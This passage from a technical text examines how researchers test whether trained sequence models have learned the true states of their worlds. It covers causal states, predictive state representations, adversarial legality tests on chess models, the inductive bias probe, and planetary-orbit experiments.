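A network could therefore ignore its destination and still score well. For example, it might track its position perfectly, divide 98 percent of its probability equally among the legal turns, and always give the end token the remaining 2 percent. It would treat any two routes to the same intersection alike, so its compression score would be 1. It would also separate different intersections by their legal turns, with a distinction precision of 1.

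The network's only errors would involve the end token, which it would allow everywhere. These errors could lower its distinction recall only when the first taxi was within four moves of its destination, because the test lists suffixes of at most five tokens. With an average of 2.15 exits per intersection, fewer than 1 percent of states would meet this condition, so recall would be at least 0.99. The network would also pass the next-token test, since its top-ranked token would always be a legal turn, but it would end its rides at random places.

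The real networks' success in reaching destinations shows that they do not behave like this. Beckmann and colleagues also tested the random-walk network's use of the destination directly, by giving the same ride two different destinations, one at the taxi's current intersection and the other at least 15 moves away. The average probability of the end token was 0.55 in the first case and below 0.001 in the second. The two states in each comparison share an intersection, and the end token is a distinguishing suffix of length one. Adding such pairs to the distinction test would take very little work and would detect a network that ignored its destination.

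## Versions for probabilistic, unbounded and unknown worlds

The test by Vafa and colleagues needs a known finite automaton that classifies every continuation as legal or illegal, but many sequences come from worlds that don't fit this description. In ordinary prose, almost any word can follow any other, so most of the information is in how likely each word is. The bracket language has a simple rule but infinitely many states. For a planet's orbit, physicists have a theory of the state but no list of legal moves. Researchers have worked on all three problems, mostly separately.

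### Causal states

Suppose the players of the two-column game have a habit. The first disk is equally likely to go in either column. After that, whenever both columns have room, the next disk goes in the same column as the last one with probability 0.7. The histories 12 and 21 still have the same legal suffixes, so they are Nerode-equivalent. But the odds are different, because the last disk went in column 2 after 12 and in column 1 after 21:

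| Rest of the game | Probability after 12 | Probability after 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 0.210 | 0.490 |
| 1212 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| 1221 | 0.063 | 0.147 |
| 2112 | 0.147 | 0.063 |
| 2121 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| 2211 | 0.490 | 0.210 |

A model that always divided its probability equally between the open columns would allow exactly the legal moves, so it would get perfect compression and distinction scores even though its predictions would not reflect the habit.

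The natural repair is to replace "the same legal suffixes" with "the same distribution over futures". Write P(w | s) for the probability that the tokens after the history s begin with the sequence w. Two histories are then equivalent if:

P(w | s) = P(w | t) for every w

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this idea in 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the classes *causal states* and compare their construction with Nerode's. They use histories that extend indefinitely into the past, but the same definition works for histories with a beginning.

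If "legal" means having a probability above zero, histories in the same causal state have the same legal suffixes. Each Nerode class therefore contains one or more whole causal states. In the game with the habit, the last move matters only when both columns have room and either token could have come last. Four boards meet this condition, (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and each splits into two causal states. The game therefore has 20 causal states, compared with 16 accepting states in the original automaton.

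Shalizi and Crutchfield describe a method for finding causal states that closely resembles Moore's algorithm. It first groups the histories that give the same probabilities for the next token. It then splits the groups using the probabilities of the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. For the game with the habit, this gives 6 groups, then 14, then all 20.

Causal states also have the property that makes Nerode's construction work, which is that adding the same token to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent. The proof takes one line. For any token a that can follow s:

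P(w | sa) = P(aw | s) / P(a | s)

If s and t are equivalent, both terms on the right are the same for s and t, so P(w | sa) = P(w | ta). The current causal state and the next token therefore determine the next causal state. An automaton built from these states is deterministic in the usual sense, even though its tokens are random.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as the whole history does, and that no smaller set of states can do so. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* adds that this matters for decisions as well as prediction. By a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick, a decision-maker who knows such a summary of the data can do as well as one who keeps all of it, however serious each kind of mistake is.

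The number of causal states measures how much of the past matters, not how random the future is. A fair coin is completely unpredictable but has only one causal state, because no history changes the odds. A very simple mechanism can produce a process with infinitely many causal states.

### Core tests

A bag with two coins is enough to show this. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it again and again without showing which one it is. Every sequence of heads and tails is possible, so there is only one Nerode class. But each head makes it more likely that the coin is the one that favours heads. The probability of heads on the next toss depends on how many more heads than tails have come up:

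| Heads minus tails so far | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.235 |
| −1 | 0.320 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.791 |

The table continues without end in both directions and no value repeats, so there are infinitely many causal states.

A finite description is still possible if we store predictions instead of naming states. Let p be the probability that the next toss is heads. The probability that the next two are both heads is always p − 0.16, and the probability of three in a row is 0.84p − 0.16. When a head comes up, p changes to (p − 0.16)/p, so two heads in a row take it from 0.5 to 0.68 and then to 0.765. This one number and a few fixed formulas give the probability of any future sequence.

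*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed describing a system's state in this way, by predictions about what an observer would see. Its systems also respond to actions. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, defines a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations that succeeds if all the observations occur when someone takes the actions. In the two-column game, an action could be to drop a disk, and the observation could be whether there was room for it. A test in which every disk must fit then succeeds exactly when the suffix is legal.

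*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) defines a set of *core tests* as one whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test, using a fixed function for each other test. This is a stronger requirement than the one for a characterising set, whose suffixes only have to tell the states apart.

The theory is simplest when these functions are linear. It uses a table with a row for every history and a column for every test, where each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. The observation table in L* is similar, but its entries are yes or no. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) shows that the number of core tests needed equals the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others.

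For the two coins, the rank is 2. The columns for "heads" and "tails" can serve as the core tests, and every other column is a weighted sum of them. For example:

P(two heads) = 0.84 · P(heads) − 0.16 · P(tails)

This agrees with a general result by Littman and Sutton that a system never needs more predictions than its smallest hidden-state model has states. The hidden state here is which coin is in use, so two predictions are enough.

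A linear description can also need more tests than a nonlinear one, so which version is more compact depends on the world. In the two-column game, the six tests 1, 11, 111, 2, 22 and 222 determine how much room each column has, and so which suffixes are legal. But the suffix 1122 is legal only if 11 and 22 both are, so its result is the product of theirs, not a weighted sum. A linear description of this game needs 16 core tests, one for each accepting state.

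### Why a tolerance does not define states

Neither causal states nor core tests can be applied directly to a trained network, because the probabilities it predicts after two different histories are almost never exactly equal. The obvious solution is to treat two histories as equivalent if the probabilities predicted after them differ by no more than some tolerance.

This relation is not transitive. For example, with the two coins and a tolerance of 0.2, two histories are within tolerance if their probabilities of heads are within 0.2 of each other after every possible suffix. Neighbouring rows of the table differ by at most 0.18, and adding the same suffix to two neighbouring histories leaves them neighbours, so every history is within tolerance of the histories one step above and below it. Histories two steps apart are not within tolerance, because some suffix moves them to −1 and 1, where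 the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.68.

The histories then cannot be divided into equivalence classes. If 0 belongs with 1 and 1 belongs with 2, then 0 would have to belong with 2, but that pair is outside the tolerance. If we merge every linked pair anyway, all histories end up in one class, including those where the probability of heads is near 0.2 and those where it is near 0.8.

Comparing only the next toss causes another problem. The histories H and HHH give heads probabilities of 0.68 and 0.79, which are within 0.2 of each other. After one more tail, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.765, which differ by more than 0.2. An automaton that merged H and HHH would have no consistent next state for a tail.

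A learner can avoid this problem by dividing the range of probabilities into fixed intervals and treating two histories as equivalent if their probabilities fall in the same intervals after every suffix. This relation is transitive, and equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same token is added to both, so it defines proper states. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* builds its method on equivalences with these two properties. But rounding separates 0.599 from 0.601 if a boundary lies between them, and it doesn't guarantee a finite automaton. With intervals of width 0.2, the two coins still have infinitely many classes, because for any two different counts, some run of heads or tails puts their probabilities on opposite sides of a boundary.

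Another approach is to assume that any two true states differ by at least μ in the probability of some token after some suffix, and that every estimate is off by less than μ/4. Estimates for the same state then differ by less than μ/2, while estimates for different states differ by more than μ/2 for at least one suffix and token. A tolerance of μ/2 therefore groups the histories correctly by state, and agreement within that tolerance is transitive on the data. However, nobody knows μ for a trained network.

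Learners that work from samples often compare each new history with the states they have already created. Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction, the algorithm in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, begins with a single state. It uses a statistical test to check whether a history's next-token frequencies fit its current state, and creates a new state if they fit no existing one. The final states partition the histories. However, the partition can depend on the order of the comparisons when some cases are borderline, and more data can reveal differences that were too small to detect before.

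A tester who knows the true probabilistic automaton can avoid grouping histories altogether. In a deterministic probabilistic automaton, each state gives a probability to every token and to stopping, and each token leads to at most one next state. After any history, the tester can look up the true probabilities and compare them with the model's. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, do this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For true probabilities P and model probabilities Q, it is:

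D(P, Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over the tokens, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the game with the habit, a model that gives each open column one half has a divergence of about 0.08 wherever the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A model that got the odds right but gave 2 percent of its probability to an illegal token would have a divergence of only 0.02. The measure detects wrong odds, which the legality test misses, but it doesn't treat an illegal move as a special kind of error.

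Snæbjarnarson and colleagues calculate the divergence separately for different states, which shows where a network is weak. One of their automata leads either to strings of the letter a or to strings with an odd number of b's. Tracking whether the count is odd takes only two states. As they included more examples of the second kind in the training data, the transformer's error levelled off, while the error of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, fell to about a tenth of that level.

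They also warn against reading too much into such scores when the number of examples isn't controlled. An automaton that rarely visits a state may also differ from other automata in other ways, such as the length of its strings. They therefore developed a method to sample training data with an exact number of visits to the state. In one set of experiments, the relationship between visits and error reversed when they used this method instead of ordinary sampling.

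### Adversarial sequences in chess

Balogh and Jelasity's soundness tests apply to worlds with any number of states. They need only a function W that gives the set of legal next tokens W(s) after each history s. For the bracket language, W(s) always contains an opening bracket, and it contains a closing bracket if at least one bracket is open. A program can calculate W(s) by counting the open brackets, so the tests work even though the language has infinitely many Nerode classes.

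Write M(a | s) for the probability that the model gives to a after s, and m(s) for the token it actually chooses, which in the main experiments is the one with the highest probability. The model is sound if:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s with at least one legal continuation

This definition needs no acceptance threshold. A single illegal choice is enough to prove that a model is not sound, so the task is to find one. In chess, the strongest attack is the one that always plays the legal White move a most likely to provoke an illegal reply b:

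a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of ( max over b ∉ W(sa) of M(b | sa) )

Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 games against each model, each from a different ten-move opening. None of their 24 models was sound, and this attack beat most of them almost every time. The attack won 97.2 percent of games against the model trained on next-token prediction with 10 million random games, compared with 67.3 percent for random legal moves.

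A separate breakdown suggests that the real difference is larger. It divides the wins into those where the model made an illegal move and those where it wrongly predicted the end of the game. The fifth column below gives the wins that neither cause accounts for:

| How the program chose White's moves | All wins | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Neither | Average moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
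| Most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 51.5 |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Made a probe's board least accurate | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9 |
| Ranked lowest by the model | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 96.7 |
| Ranked highest by the model | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 46.7 |

The unexplained wins are most common in the two rows with the longest games. Many probably come from games that ran past the 150 moves in the training data, where many of the models break down. If we count only wins with a stated cause, the strongest attack won 94.7 percent of games and random play won 25.7 percent.

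The fourth row uses the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues, which did no better than random moves overall when the model always chose its most likely token. They did better than random moves when the model picked its replies at random from its four most likely tokens. In that setting, the detours won 94.4 percent of games and the strongest attack won 95.8 percent. How sound a model appears therefore depends partly on how a program turns the model's probabilities into moves.

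The attack also shows what kinds of rule a model gets wrong. Balogh and Jelasity found that the strongest attack caused more mistakes about how pieces may move, such as moving a rook diagonally, than the other attacks did. These mistakes suggest a problem with the rules, whereas trying to move a piece from an empty square suggests that the model has lost track of the board. Models trained on random games made rule errors mostly with the king, and next-token models trained on large sets of human or computer games made them mostly with pawns. The same attack succeeded against 24 further models, which used the LLaMA architecture, at similar or higher rates.

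A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The attack searches only one reply ahead, so it can miss an error that takes several moves to set up. Even a sound model can have the wrong states. One example is the model that always stays put on the line. Another is a model of the bracket language that counts open brackets only up to 10. It outputs a closing bracket if its count is above zero and an opening bracket otherwise. The count never exceeds the true number of open brackets, so the model never closes one that isn't open, and no adversary can beat it.

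But the model behaves identically after ten opening brackets and after eleven, although a suffix of eleven closing brackets is legal only in the second case. The soundness test can't detect this fault because it doesn't compare a model's behaviour after different histories. It also can't detect the opposite fault, where a model chooses different moves after two games that led to the same position, because both moves may be legal.

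To learn more than whether the chosen move is legal, Balogh and Jelasity had to bring back a threshold. In an additional experiment, they let Wᴹ(s) be the set of moves with a probability of at least 0.01 and measured its overlap with the true set:

overlap = |W(s) ∩ Wᴹ(s)| / |W(s) ∪ Wᴹ(s)|

For example, a model that allows three of the four legal moves and one illegal move scores 3/5. On this measure, models trained on random games agreed with the rules better than models trained on expert or human games. Training a model to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves reduced the difference.

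### The inductive bias probe

In some worlds, legality rules out almost no sequences. In a list of a planet's coordinates, for example, any position can in principle follow any other, and a physicist wants to know whether a network has learned about masses and velocities. Vafa and colleagues (2025) test this by giving the network a little training on a new task. A network that organises histories by their true state should then generalise from one history to others in the same state. They call the method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others.

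The researcher supplies a function φ that maps each history x to a proposed state φ(x). For a world with finitely many states, the probe is the random-label experiment described earlier, in which each of 100 copies of the network trains on 100 labelled histories and then predicts labels for other histories.

Write m_D(x) for the label that a network predicts for x after training on the data set D. The two scores are probabilities over random pairs of histories and random data sets:

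R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same predictions for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ when the states differ. They correspond to compression and distinction in the earlier test, and each is again easy to satisfy alone. For example, a network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB.

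With random labels, two different states have the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of only one half. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores. In their appendix they describe a rescaled score of 0 as perfect, but in the results table they describe 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative, which fits how they interpret the numbers.

They tested five kinds of network on the walk along a line of five positions and on Othello, after ordinary next-token training:

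| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The other four architectures process a sequence by updating a running summary, and all four did better than the transformer on the line. All five networks scored high when the line had only two positions, and their scores fell as Vafa and colleagues added more positions.

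In Othello, training on games did not make the transformer generalise better by board. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.708 on R-IB and 0.843 on D-IB, while the one trained on games scored 0.703 and 0.624. This is consistent with the near-perfect compression score of the earlier Othello network trained on synthetic games. A network can allow the same moves after two games that reach the same board without using the board to generalise when it learns an unrelated task.

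All five networks were worse at distinguishing states with the same legal next moves than states with different ones. In Othello, their D-IB scores were between 0.458 and 0.553 for pairs with the same moves and between 0.610 and 0.798 for the others. On the line, the ranges were 0.626 to 0.873 and 0.710 to 0.952, respectively. The networks thus tend to group states as Moore's algorithm would if it stopped after comparing single next moves.

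The scores also depend on the amount of extra training data. With 10 labelled Othello games instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 games, they were 0.578 and 0.853. A network tends to give the same answer everywhere when it has seen few examples. As it sees more, it distinguishes more histories, including some that are in the same state. A pair of scores therefore describes a network together with a training procedure.

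Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe predicts how well a network will learn useful new tasks. They trained the Othello networks to judge, for example, which player had more disks on the board or along its edges. They compared the results with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which is higher for a better inductive bias. They reported only the absolute values of the correlations, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

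The published scores do not support this argument. Recalculating the correlations between the ratio and the networks' prediction loss gives the same magnitudes, but all three are positive, so a higher ratio went with *worse* predictions. Most of the effect comes from the RNN with random weights. Its D-IB was 0.990, so the division gave it by far the highest ratio, about 23, although it did worst on the edge task. The results do show that next-token training helped every architecture on every new task.

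### Orbits

Continuous states of a world can be similar without being equal, so the probe has to compare degrees of similarity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of coordinates. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. The proposed state was the Newtonian one, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

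They then created 100 small data sets in which the output was a linear function of this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. For each pair of inputs, they measured the distance between a copy's two predictions and averaged it over all the copies. They compared this with the distance for an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. If the network organised orbits as Newton did, the two distances would match. Instead, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

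A second experiment tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict the size of this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to an oracle's predictions.

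The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because Nerode's definition separates states only by their futures. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun, so two systems that differ only in that mass have almost the same futures. Separating them would barely improve the predictions of a network that learns only from coordinates, whereas the oracle received the mass as part of the state. For predicting orbits, the Newtonian description has nearly redundant states, like the coloured disks in the two-column game.

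Vafa and colleagues ran further experiments that answer much of this objection. They gave the network two known force values from each system in the test set, so that it could work out the effect of the masses and only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The results were still poor, and the best-fitting formula for this network's predictions was m₁/eʳ.

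A smaller version of the experiment tested three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training text certainly included Newton's law, so they failed to recognise from a few numbers that it applied. All three models are now old, and the experiment covered only five solar systems.
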